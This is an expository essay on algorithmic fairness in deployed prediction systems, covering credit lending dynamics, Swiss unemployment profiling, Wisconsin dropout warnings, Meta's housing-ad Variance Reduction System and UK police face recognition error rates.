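In Valdrighi and colleagues' comparison, lending becomes fairer when fewer people are turned down, but an approval can still leave a borrower worse off. If rejection leaves a credit score unchanged, repayment raises it by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, borrowers break even on average at a 67% chance of repaying. The lender breaks even at 83%, so borrowers between the two thresholds gain on average from loans that the lender expects to lose money on. Below 67%, an approval reduces the rejection rate but also lowers the borrower's expected score.

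A lender that judges itself by accuracy may mistake this damage for progress. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 45% chance of repaying, and the lender considers rejecting someone who would have repaid as bad as approving someone who defaults. If it rejects them all, it makes 45 errors. If it approves them all, 45 repay and their chance of repaying stays at 45%, while 55 default and their chance drops to 10% (another invented figure). Next time, the lender approves the 45 again, and about 25 of them default. It rejects the other 55, of whom about six would have repaid. Its errors have fallen from 45 to about 30 because the earlier defaults made 55 people more predictably bad risks. Those people are much worse off, and nobody's credit has improved.

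Valdrighi and colleagues found the same pattern in an extreme simulation in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. Giving fairness more weight lowered Black applicants' average chance of repayment and improved the lender's accuracy. The lender's performance did not improve when measured only by profits and losses on the loans it made. Profit is therefore less misleading than accuracy here, but a lender should also track how its borrowers' credit changes.

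Fairness metrics can mislead in a similar way. Suppose being rejected for a loan damages people's prospects more than defaulting would. A lender that rejects more applicants then makes them less likely to repay, so fewer of them count as wrongly rejected. A metric that counts only rejections of creditworthy people will improve because the lender has made people less creditworthy.

### How much depends on the assumed dynamics

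These models disagree about what happens to the same applicant:

| | Liu and colleagues | Valdrighi and colleagues, main simulation | Palit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| After repayment | Score +75 | Score +75 | Wealth rises |
| After default | Score −150 | Score −150 | No change |
| After rejection | No change | Score −50 | No change |
| Approval beats rejection, on average, for people with a repayment chance above | 67% | 44% | 0% |
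| Past decisions affect who applies | No | No | Yes |

Under the first model, someone with a 50% chance of repaying should be rejected for her own good, but under the other two she should be approved. So the warning that demographic parity can harm borrowers depends on defaults doing serious damage and rejections doing little, while the finding that lending to almost everyone brings equality depends on defaults doing no damage. A fairness metric alone can't show whether a lending rule will help, because it contains no information about what the loan does to the borrower. This conclusion depends less on the exact numbers than the other two do.

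A lender could measure these effects instead of assuming them. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, use records of what happened to past applicants, such as their savings rate two years after the decision. To predict the effect of a new model, they give each recorded outcome the weight

chance that the new model makes the same decision / chance that the old model made it

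If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time and the new one would approve them 60% of the time, the algorithm counts the outcomes of those who got loans three times. It returns a model only if it can show with high confidence that the protected group's outcomes will meet a chosen standard.

Reweighting outcomes is more useful than balancing labels, because outcomes show what happened to people. But if the old lender never approved a certain kind of applicant, there are no outcomes for that group to reweight. The guarantee also fails if conditions change while the lender waits for results, which becomes more likely as the wait gets longer.

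### Thin credit files

All of these lenders start from a score that indicates how likely each applicant is to repay. Real scores predict repayment less well for some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to data on their mortgages, incomes and likely ethnicity. To get around the problem of selective labels, they judged rejected mortgage applicants by whether they fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. A standard measure of how well a score ranks people by risk was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants with low incomes than for those with higher incomes.

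One reason is thin credit files, which contain few loans or only a few years of history. Blattner explains in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that a single default several years ago "may not tell much about the future". In a thin file, such a default can still lower the score disproportionately.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether better modelling would help. They trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 23% of them from minorities, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Training a separate model for each group did little to narrow the gap in accuracy, and neither did reweighting the data so that the groups counted equally. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans, past defaults and less variety in types of credit, explained about half of the gap. The rest was mostly among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that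 some lenders do not report missed payments, and that some people's finances may be inherently harder to predict, in which case fuller files would not close the whole gap.

Weights cannot replace the missing information. Imagine 200 applicants with identical thin credit files. Half have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 45% chance, but nothing in the files tells them apart. A model estimates a 70% chance for everyone, and a bank that requires 80% rejects them all. If the developer doubles the weight of people who repaid similar loans in the past, the estimate rises to 82% and the bank approves everyone. If a borrower's credit score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default, the safer half gain about 64 points on average and the riskier half lose about 49. The average score rises by 7.5 points, so the group has improved by Liu and colleagues' measure, even though half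 its members can expect to lose points. No choice of weights lets the bank approve only the safer half, because the model must give identical files the same estimate.

Better information would let the bank separate them. Using a model of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would shrink the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been rejected even though lending to them already made economic sense. Blattner and Nelson did not test a way to provide this better information.

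Thin files also make rejection more harmful than Liu and colleagues assume. Someone who cannot borrow does not build a repayment record, so the next lender has just as little evidence. Blattner and Nelson describe how unequal access to credit can perpetuate itself in this way. A small first loan could provide the missing evidence at limited cost to the lender, but it would still be a risk for the borrower, since a default would be one of the few things in the file.

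## Swiss job-seeker profiling: judging a model by its effect on inequality

Employment agencies face much the same problem as lenders, because a score may predict who will struggle but not how a decision will affect them. About a third of OECD countries use statistical models to assess unemployed people (Rambjer, *Prediction versus Discretion*, 2025). Many of these models estimate who will still be out of work a year later, and agencies use the estimates to decide who gets training or extra help. Other agencies, including Germany's, still rely on caseworkers' judgement (*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, 2026).

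In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) ask whether using such a model would widen or narrow the gap between women and men in long-term unemployment. They call this approach prospective fairness.

### Comparing the gap before and after

Prospective fairness compares how a social good, such as having a job, is distributed before a model comes into use with how it will probably be distributed afterwards. For the gender gap, the quantity of interest is

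(women's rate − men's rate) after deployment − (women's rate − men's rate) before deployment

The training data come from a time when caseworkers chose programmes without the model. Once the model is deployed, its scores influence which programmes caseworkers choose, and those choices influence whether people find work. A metric computed on the training data compares scores with past outcomes, so it does not measure this effect.

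Employment services can use the same score to make opposite decisions. In Flanders, the service uses risk scores to contact the people at highest risk first. Austria's service planned to concentrate help on people with medium job prospects, arguing that expensive courses would do little for the others. Its model counted care obligations against women but not men. A woman with a high risk score for that reason would be contacted sooner in Flanders but might lose help in Austria.

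### Why a metric can fail once the model is in use

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a model can satisfy a fairness metric in training and violate it in use, even if neither the model nor the population changes. This can happen with any metric that involves outcomes, such as equal opportunity or equal predictive values, because predictions change decisions, which change outcomes.

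In their example, a lender's decisions affect who becomes a homeowner. A low-income applicant has a 30% chance of buying a home without a loan and an 81% chance with one. The lender approves 30% of low-income applicants, so 45% of them end up buying. A model that predicts they won't buy is therefore right 55% of the time in both groups it covers. Suppose the lender responds to these predictions by approving 90% of low-income applicants in the poorer group. About 76% of them then buy homes, so the extra loans help people but lower the prediction's accuracy in that group to 24%, while it stays at 55% in the other.

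Zezulka and Genin describe such failures as inevitable, but Mishler and Dalmasso prove only that the metric fails if the new decisions change its value by different amounts in the two groups. It would still hold if, for instance, staff ignored the model. Demographic parity also still holds as long as the same kinds of people apply, because it compares only predictions.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend comparing predictions with what would have happened to each person without the intervention, an outcome that new decisions do not change. Zezulka and Genin accept that this solves the stability problem, but point out that the comparison still doesn't measure the model's effect on inequality.

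### Forecasting from old records

An agency has no outcomes from a policy it has not tried. Zezulka and Genin prove that it can still forecast each group's rate of long-term unemployment from existing records if five conditions hold:

- Each recorded outcome is the result of the programme that the person actually received.
- The records contain everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice and the person's chance of finding work.
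- The new policy offers people only programmes that some similar people received before.
- Each programme continues to work equally well for the same kind of person.
- The mix of people who become unemployed stays the same.

The forecast for a group is then a sum over all types of people in it and all programmes:

share of the group belonging to the type × chance that the new policy gives this type the programme × past rate of long-term unemployment among people of this type who had the programme

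In an invented example, 60 of 100 women have recent work experience and 40 do not. A course reduces the risk of long-term unemployment from 30% to 25% for women with recent experience and from 60% to 45% for those without. If a tenth of each group gets the course, the overall rate of long-term unemployment among the women is 41.1%. If all ten places go to women without recent experience, the rate falls to 40.5%. Repeating the calculation for men gives the new gap between women and men.

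### The Swiss simulation

Zezulka and Genin applied this method to records of about 100,000 people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They kept only the German-speaking cantons and tested policies on 32,148 people. Of these, 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men became long-term unemployed, meaning out of work for 12 consecutive months.

The agency offered six kinds of programme. The researchers estimated that vocational training and computer courses each cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, and language courses by 5, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. The three most effective kinds of course had room for only 5% of the people in the test.

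The simulated agency ranked people by predicted risk, then gave each person the programme that would help them most among those with places left. One version put the people at highest risk first, as in Flanders. The other began with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, a simplified form of the Austrian plan. The researchers ran each version with ordinary scores and with scores constrained towards demographic parity or equal opportunity between the sexes. The table gives rates of long-term unemployment (gaps come from unrounded figures):

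| Who comes first | Constraint on the scores | Women | Men | Gap, in points | Gap with five times as many places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2003 | – | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 | – |
| Highest risk | None | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Highest risk | Demographic parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Highest risk | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Middle risk | None | 40.5% | 37.1% | 3.4 | 1.2 |
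| Middle risk | Demographic parity | 40.8% | 36.9% | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Middle risk | Equal opportunity | 40.8% | 36.9% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Every policy helped both sexes, but the fairness constraints left a wider gap between them than the ordinary scores did. Women really were at higher risk of long-term unemployment, and the constraints made their risk scores more like men's. This moved women down the queue, so more of the good courses went to men. When the highest-risk people were given courses first, the equal opportunity constraint left about 70 more women and 70 fewer men in long-term unemployment than the ordinary scores did.

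Zezulka and Genin conclude that the constraints undermined efforts both to narrow the gap and to reduce overall long-term unemployment. Their figures support only the first claim, since the constraints changed who benefited but not how many people did. The overall rate was 38.6% under all six simulated policies in the table, and 34.5% or 34.6% with five times as many places.

The unconstrained score looks bad by some of the standards used for COMPAS. With a 50% cutoff, the share of women it predicted would become long-term unemployed was 11.6 percentage points higher than the share of men, about three times the real difference. In this case, though, overstating the difference led to more training for women.

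The results didn't support Austria's argument for focusing on the middle group either. Putting the highest-risk people first led to the same overall rate and a slightly smaller gender gap.

### Predicting who benefits

A person's risk of long-term unemployment does not show how much a course would help them. Suppose a course has one place, and would lower one person's risk from 70% to 65% or another's from 50% to 30%. If the place goes to the person at higher risk, the first person gets it, although the second person's risk would fall four times as much.

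In the simulation, choosing the right programme mattered more than any fairness constraint. When the agency put the highest-risk people first but assigned programmes at random, 40.0% of people became long-term unemployed. Giving each person the most effective programme available reduced this to 38.6%. With five times as many places, the figures were 38.3% and 34.6%. The simulated agency always ranked people by risk, so these results do not show that ranking them by benefit would work better.

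Rambjer explains that choosing the people at highest risk produces the most employment only if a programme's effect shrinks steadily as a person's chance of finding work unaided rises. Otherwise, an agency has to choose between helping those in the worst position and getting the most people into work. It may reasonably prefer the first, but it can't settle that choice by prediction.

A large French experiment supports matching help to each job-seeker's problem. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) found that many job-seekers were too pessimistic and searched too little. Motivational support made them search harder and improved their chances of finding work. Suggestions of other occupations, the standard digital advice, mainly helped people who were looking in the wrong places.

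### Weak points in the forecast

Zezulka and Genin use records from 2003 to compare policies under the conditions of that year. The records are a poor guide to how many Swiss women would find work today, but they are better suited to this comparison.

The greatest risk is that the records omit something caseworkers knew. If caseworkers sent their least motivated clients on courses, for example, the courses would look less effective than they were. *What Works for the Unemployed?* shows this problem in Danish data. Chance largely determined which caseworker people got, and some caseworkers assigned more training than others, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from the choice of trainee. Classroom training raised employment by 29% after two years for people whose assignment depended on the caseworker. This benefit did not appear in an ordinary regression, which adjusts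 only for recorded characteristics. The Swiss records are unusually rich and include caseworkers' own assessments of their clients, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The simulated gains may also be too large. The simulation used the same estimates to assign people to programmes and to measure how well those programmes worked, so a course that looked effective by chance would be chosen more often and then counted as a success. It also assumes that courses remain as effective with five times as many places. But training does not create vacancies, and if a trained woman gets a job that another applicant would have had, unemployment does not fall. The records include local unemployment rates but cannot show how many employers would hire additional trained people.

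It also matters which inequality is measured. The gap between Swiss citizens and non-citizens was 15.8 points, four times the gender gap. Putting the highest-risk people first and choosing programmes well cut it to 9.5 points without any constraint, and adding the gender constraints made little difference to that figure. An evaluation that compared only women and men would miss this reduction, which was the policy's largest effect on inequality.

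### When caseworkers see the predictions

The simulation assumes that an agency can turn predictions into decisions. Switzerland had already tested this in 2005. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a trial that gave randomly chosen caseworkers an estimate of how well each programme would work for each client. The caseworkers remained free to decide.

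Caseworkers with access to the predictions looked them up for only 37% of their clients. The programme they chose matched the top recommendation in 12% of cases, the same share as among caseworkers who could not see the recommendations. In a survey, about 40% of caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation, whereas the law emphasised a rapid return to work. More accurate or fairer predictions would therefore probably have had little effect on which programmes these caseworkers chose.

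In Sweden, caseworkers do act on a risk model's recommendations, but they can override them. New job-seekers book a meeting without choosing their caseworker, so comparing caseworkers resembles a randomised trial. Using data from 2022, Rambjer found that overrides made things worse on average. Among people left to look for work on their own, employment was 1.3 points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had followed the model. This suggests that caseworkers left out people who needed help more than those the model would have left out.

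The model recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their chances of finding work seemed to justify. Caseworkers reduced this imbalance by sending more natives to programmes. Employment then fell among natives and did not change among immigrants. An auditor who compared only assignments would have missed this and recorded an improvement in fairness.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Agencies can also evaluate a tool after years of use. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a score for each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, along with a label of low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied the tool's effects.

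The model predicted graduation well. About 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which here meant comparing pupils just on either side of the cutoff for the high-risk label. These pupils had nearly identical scores, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the cutoff would be due to the label.

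The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by about 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. The label may therefore have had a substantial benefit or none, and the estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff. If the effect was weak, one possible reason is that schools lacked the guidance or money to act on the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that nobody systematically recorded what help the pupils received, so even a clear result would not have shown schools which help to repeat.

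The scores also ranked groups unfairly. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 35% and non-white pupils close to 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white pupils first. Perdomo and colleagues recommend correcting such disparities, but a correction helps only if pupils higher on the list get useful support.

They also question whether schools need individual scores. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and within a school, test scores, race and other individual characteristics were only weakly related to graduation. Selecting pupils by the characteristics of their school and district would therefore find a group at least as suitable for help as selecting them by individual scores would, provided the help works about equally well for anyone who is not already very likely to graduate. This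 result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's school districts are, and the researchers caution against assuming it holds in places like New York City.

### Randomised trials

The best evidence that predicting benefit can help in practice comes from another Swiss programme. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts how likely a refugee is to find work in each of the 26 cantons. Between 2020 and 2023, officials received either the model's recommendation or a random one that obeyed the same quotas, and neither the officials nor the refugees knew which it was. Both groups of refugees were spread across the cantons in the same proportions, so any gain came from better matches, not from sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

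Over three years, refugees placed with the model's help worked in 24.5% of months, against 22.3% for the others. After three years, the share of their households with at least one working adult was 5.2 percentage points higher. Officials followed 97% of recommendations, far more than the job centres did in 2005, probably partly because placement officers had never met the refugees and had little other information about them.

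The trial also shows that a model can lose its benefit when the relationship between people, places and jobs changes. The model was trained on pre-pandemic records, and it produced no measurable gain for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain was 3.9 points. Regular retraining could not correct for such a change quickly, because a three-year outcome takes three years to observe. The main results are for refugees as a whole, so they do not show whether the model narrowed any gap between groups.

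*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) did measure such gaps. In a Colorado county, teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of families, the teams could see a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers used hospital records to judge the results because foster care depends on social workers' decisions.

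Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams investigated no more families than before. They didn't simply follow the score. Judging by their notes, the score seems to have saved them from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They also investigated fewer Black children at low predicted risk, with no detectable increase in harm.

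Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large when teams had the score, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Black children made up less than 4% of the sample. The model had learned from past decisions that were probably biased, and nobody had rebalanced its data by race. The result is therefore some evidence that a tool can reduce inequality without a corrected dataset if the people using it have other information and use it well.

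Small effects on inequality are hard to confirm in any trial. In the Swiss simulation, the equal opportunity constraint widened the gender gap from 3.2 to 4.1 points. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 370,000 job-seekers for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With five times as many course places, the constraint widened the gap from 0.9 to 3.0 points, and a trial would need about 65,000 job-seekers. Few agencies could run a trial that large, but a much smaller one could test the assumptions behind the forecast, such as whether caseworkers use the scores and whether the courses work. An agency with too few places for everyone could also assign some by lottery to measure the courses' effect without helping fewer people.

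## Meta's housing ads: correcting who is reached while the system runs

An advertising platform can measure within hours who has seen an ad, whereas an employment agency may wait a year to learn how a decision affected a job-seeker. The platform can therefore correct an imbalance in who sees the ad while the campaign is still running. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began doing this for American housing ads in January 2023, under a settlement with the Justice Department.

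### How a neutral ad reaches an unequal audience

A landlord who advertises on Facebook sets a budget, chooses who may see the ad, such as adults in one city, and leaves the rest to Meta. Each time one of these people is about to see an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among all the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which the ads compete:

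total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta's software normally sets the bid for each person too, within the advertiser's budget. Suppose the landlord's bid is $10 per click, and ignore the quality score (the figures are invented):

| | Predicted chance of a click | Value of the housing ad | Value of the best rival ad | Winner |
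|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0% | 10 cents | 9 cents | Housing ad |
| Ben | 0.8% | 8 cents | 9 cents | Rival |
| Cara | 1.0% | 10 cents | 12 cents | Rival |

Ben doesn't see the housing ad because the model predicts he is less likely to click. Cara is as likely to click as Ann, but she doesn't see the ad either because other advertisers will pay more to reach her. If people like Ben or Cara belong mostly to one race or sex, the ad reaches groups unequally even though the landlord excluded nobody.

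Imana and colleagues cite a field test by Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) as early evidence of such bias. The test used an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation was that younger women are a sought-after audience and cost more to reach, so a system designed to keep costs down showed the ad to more men.

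Better training data might help Ben if the model underestimates his interest. It would not help Cara, because the prediction about her is already right. She misses the ad only because of other advertisers' bids.

### What the settlement required

Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, Meta had already limited the targeting options for housing ads and restricted the information used by a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. A later audit, which Imana and colleagues cite, still found demographic bias in the modified tool.

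The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the suit challenged the targeting options, the customer-matching tool and the algorithms that determine who in the chosen audience sees an ad. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, Meta agreed to stop using the customer-matching tool for housing ads and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty available. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

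"Variance" here has a special meaning. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares an ad's actual audience with its eligible audience, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The comparison counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears to someone. For each ad,

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of eligible impressions − group's share of the ad's impressions|

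Eligible impressions are all the ads that the eligible audience saw in those 30 days, so heavy users count for more. If men and women each have half of the eligible impressions but men get 40% of the ad's impressions, the variance is 10%. A tenth of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to match the benchmark.

The benchmark is based on whatever audience remains after the advertiser's targeting. If a landlord advertises only in a town where white users account for 90% of eligible impressions, an ad that shows 90% of its impressions to white users has zero variance. The VRS corrects the disparities that Meta's delivery adds, but not the segregation that shaped the eligible audience. It also covers only sex and race, although the Fair Housing Act protects other groups too, including disabled people and families with children.

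While an ad runs, the VRS repeatedly measures the ad's variance. A machine-learning model then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer to bring the audience closer to the benchmark. Raising the landlord's bid by 25%, for example, would increase the ad's value to 10 cents for Ben and 12.5 cents for Cara, enough to win both auctions. The model receives a numerical summary of the potential viewer and the latest variance figures, but not any individual's race or sex. The advertiser never learns what the model changed.

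Meta does not store its users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes when it measures variance. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

### The targets and the official verdict

The settlement sets a target for the share of housing ads whose variance must stay within 5% or 10%. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) announced targets that would rise during the first year. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, gives later results. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

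| | Target by April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. Ads with fewer impressions did not count.

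Both sides presented the system as a success from the start. In a U.S. Department of Justice statement in January 2023, Kristen Clarke, then head of its Civil Rights Division, called the agreement on targets "a pivotal step" in holding Meta accountable. Meta (2023) said that ideas about fairness in advertising were still developing but it could not wait for a consensus.

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from totals for each ad, which Meta supplied. Meta had proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, with the department's consent. Guidehouse also tested the method on artificial data and found that the result depends somewhat on how race is estimated. Meta assigns a person to a race if the estimated probability reaches 50%. Raising that cutoff to 60% lowered the share of artificial ads within the 5% limit from 54.1% to 52.2% and raised the share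 within the 10% limit from 78.6% to 80.5%. Meta exceeded its real targets for race by more than these differences, so the choice of cutoff probably did not change the verdict. Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs.

### An outside test with real ads

Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and once undeclared. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead.

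The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records. Each list had 30,000 people and was balanced by race and sex. Meta doesn't report the race of an ad's viewers, so the lists included Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and the researchers inferred race from viewers' locations. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a $20 budget. The two copies went to separate audiences so they wouldn't bid against each other, and the researchers repeated each comparison on three audiences. With six ads and separate tests for race and sex, this made 36 pairs of ads.

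The VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct.

Outsiders cannot see Meta's benchmark, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the VRS. This favours the system, because it judges those ads against their own average. But the estimate has some independent support, because the average audience was 42% Black and 58% white, close to the 43% and 57% among the accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists.

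On average, ads with the VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching each person cost 12.0% more. The way the auction sets prices may explain this. If the winner pays roughly what the best rival ad is worth, an impression costs 9 cents for Ann and 12 cents for Cara. An $18 budget then buys 200 impressions for people like Ann, but only about 171 if half must go to people like Cara. The VRS can also lower bids for groups that an ad reaches too often, so the ad loses some cheap impressions.

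Without the VRS, the hair-product ad went mostly to Black users and women. Imana and colleagues examined who lost out when the VRS corrected this. In four of six tests, both of the groups being compared saw the ad less. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial number of viewers and the other had no corresponding gain. This is levelling down, as in the reweighted medical models. The evidence is limited, though, because the ad being corrected favoured Black women. The results might differ for a housing ad that favours white users.

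Meta says it also uses the VRS for job and credit ads, where the settlement does not require it. In a smaller test with the hair-product ad, Black users made up 43 to 44% of the audience when the researchers declared it a housing ad, 55 to 60% when they declared it a job or credit ad, and 60 to 65% when they did not declare it. The voluntary version seems much weaker, although one ad and three audiences are too few to tell how it treats job and credit ads in general.

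### A cheaper correction

Reaching people whom other advertisers want often costs more, but Meta's method may cost more than it needs to. In another 36 tests, Imana and colleagues compared a single $20 campaign under the VRS with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of these tests, the four campaigns reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person.

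Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and Imana and colleagues do not present the method as a finished solution. Most landlords could not use it, because they don't know the race of their potential audience and the settlement barred Meta from offering race as a targeting option for housing ads. Meta could split the budget itself, using the race estimates it already makes for the VRS, but running separate campaigns by estimated race could also raise legal questions. Meta could also absorb part of the cost by changing how it prices these ads.

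### How to meet the targets without helping anyone

The settlement set targets for who saw the ads, so it covered disparities caused by rival bids as well as those caused by faulty predictions. Correcting the training data could not cover both. But Imana and colleagues identify three ways Meta could meet the targets without improving people's access to housing.

- **Counting impressions.** If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets half of the impressions. With an evenly split eligible audience, the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have learned of the home. Counting the people reached would expose this.
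- **Levelling down.** Suppose an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women once each, and the eligible audience is again evenly split. Cutting the men to 400 reduces the variance from 10% to zero without informing one more woman. A rule that total reach must not fall would rule this out.
- **Leaving out large advertisers.** An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards the targets as one with a million. Meta could therefore correct many small campaigns and leave the largest alone.

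To show how much the last gap could matter, Imana and colleagues used public data on about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions. The 10% limit for race allows 19% of ads to miss it. Those ads would account for 79% of all impressions if they were the largest, compared with about 19% if Meta chose them at random.

This calculation shows what the terms allow, and there is no evidence that Meta did it. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, since ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than the wider set that included smaller ads. But a campaign with 1,000 impressions is still small. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large advertisers. They also want the reviewer to compare the sizes of ads that meet the limits with the sizes of those that don't, which Guidehouse could do with the data it already receives.

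Even a target based on people reached would measure only who learns that a home is available. A landlord could still turn down every Black applicant.

### Is the system still in force?

The settlement's term ended on June 27, 2026, as did the court's authority over the case. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, shows no extension. Unless the court granted one later, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the VRS, meet the targets or submit to review. The department's promise not to sue over the same practices ended with the settlement, so it could now sue over later ads. Its June 2026 opinion against disparate-impact guidelines in employment suggests that it may not want to.

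It is unclear whether Meta still uses the VRS voluntarily. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that Meta still had a special category for employment, housing and financial ads on August 27, 2026. Declaring an ad in that category used to switch on the VRS, but the category also restricts targeting, so Meta could keep the category even if the VRS no longer adjusts bids.

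Official reports do not settle the matter either. The latest one listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) covers May to August 2024, and the department last updated that page in January 2025. But any advertiser can use the method that Imana and colleagues used. For $40 a pair, researchers could run the same ads again and see whether declaring an ad as housing still changes who sees it.

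## The argument from structural injustice, tested on police face recognition

Suppose police cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, and the software reports a false match once in every 10,000 scans, whatever the person's race. Two groups have 100,000 members each, none of them wanted. If the police scan everyone in the first group once and everyone in the second four times, they will get about 10 false matches in the first group and 40 in the second. A person in the second group is four times as likely to be wrongly matched, even though the software has the same error rate for both groups.

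The number of wrongful stops is roughly

people × scans per person × false match rate × chance that police act on a false match

More varied training photos can only lower the false match rate. Critics who see discrimination as structural say that debiasing generally has the same limit, because it doesn't change the institutions that decide whom to check and what to do next.

### What official tests found

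Every British police force can run retrospective searches, which compare a photo of an unknown suspect, such as one from CCTV, with photos taken of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the national database at about 19 million photos and the number of searches at about 25,000 a month.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is an official test of the software behind these searches, made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory took photos of 401 volunteers and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, both with and without their own photo in it. The software gives each candidate a similarity score, and police can ignore candidates below a chosen threshold. The last four columns give the share of searches that returned somebody although the right person was not in the database:

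| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate at a threshold of 0.80 could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, but chance cannot explain the gap. The Home Office does not disclose the threshold that police use, but it says the system finds a person who is in the database more than 99% of the time. On these figures, that suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are wide.

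Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. It is unclear how many of the lost leads were right. On the laboratory's good-quality photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would lose only about 7 in 100 correct matches, but blurred CCTV images score lower, so the real loss may have been much larger.

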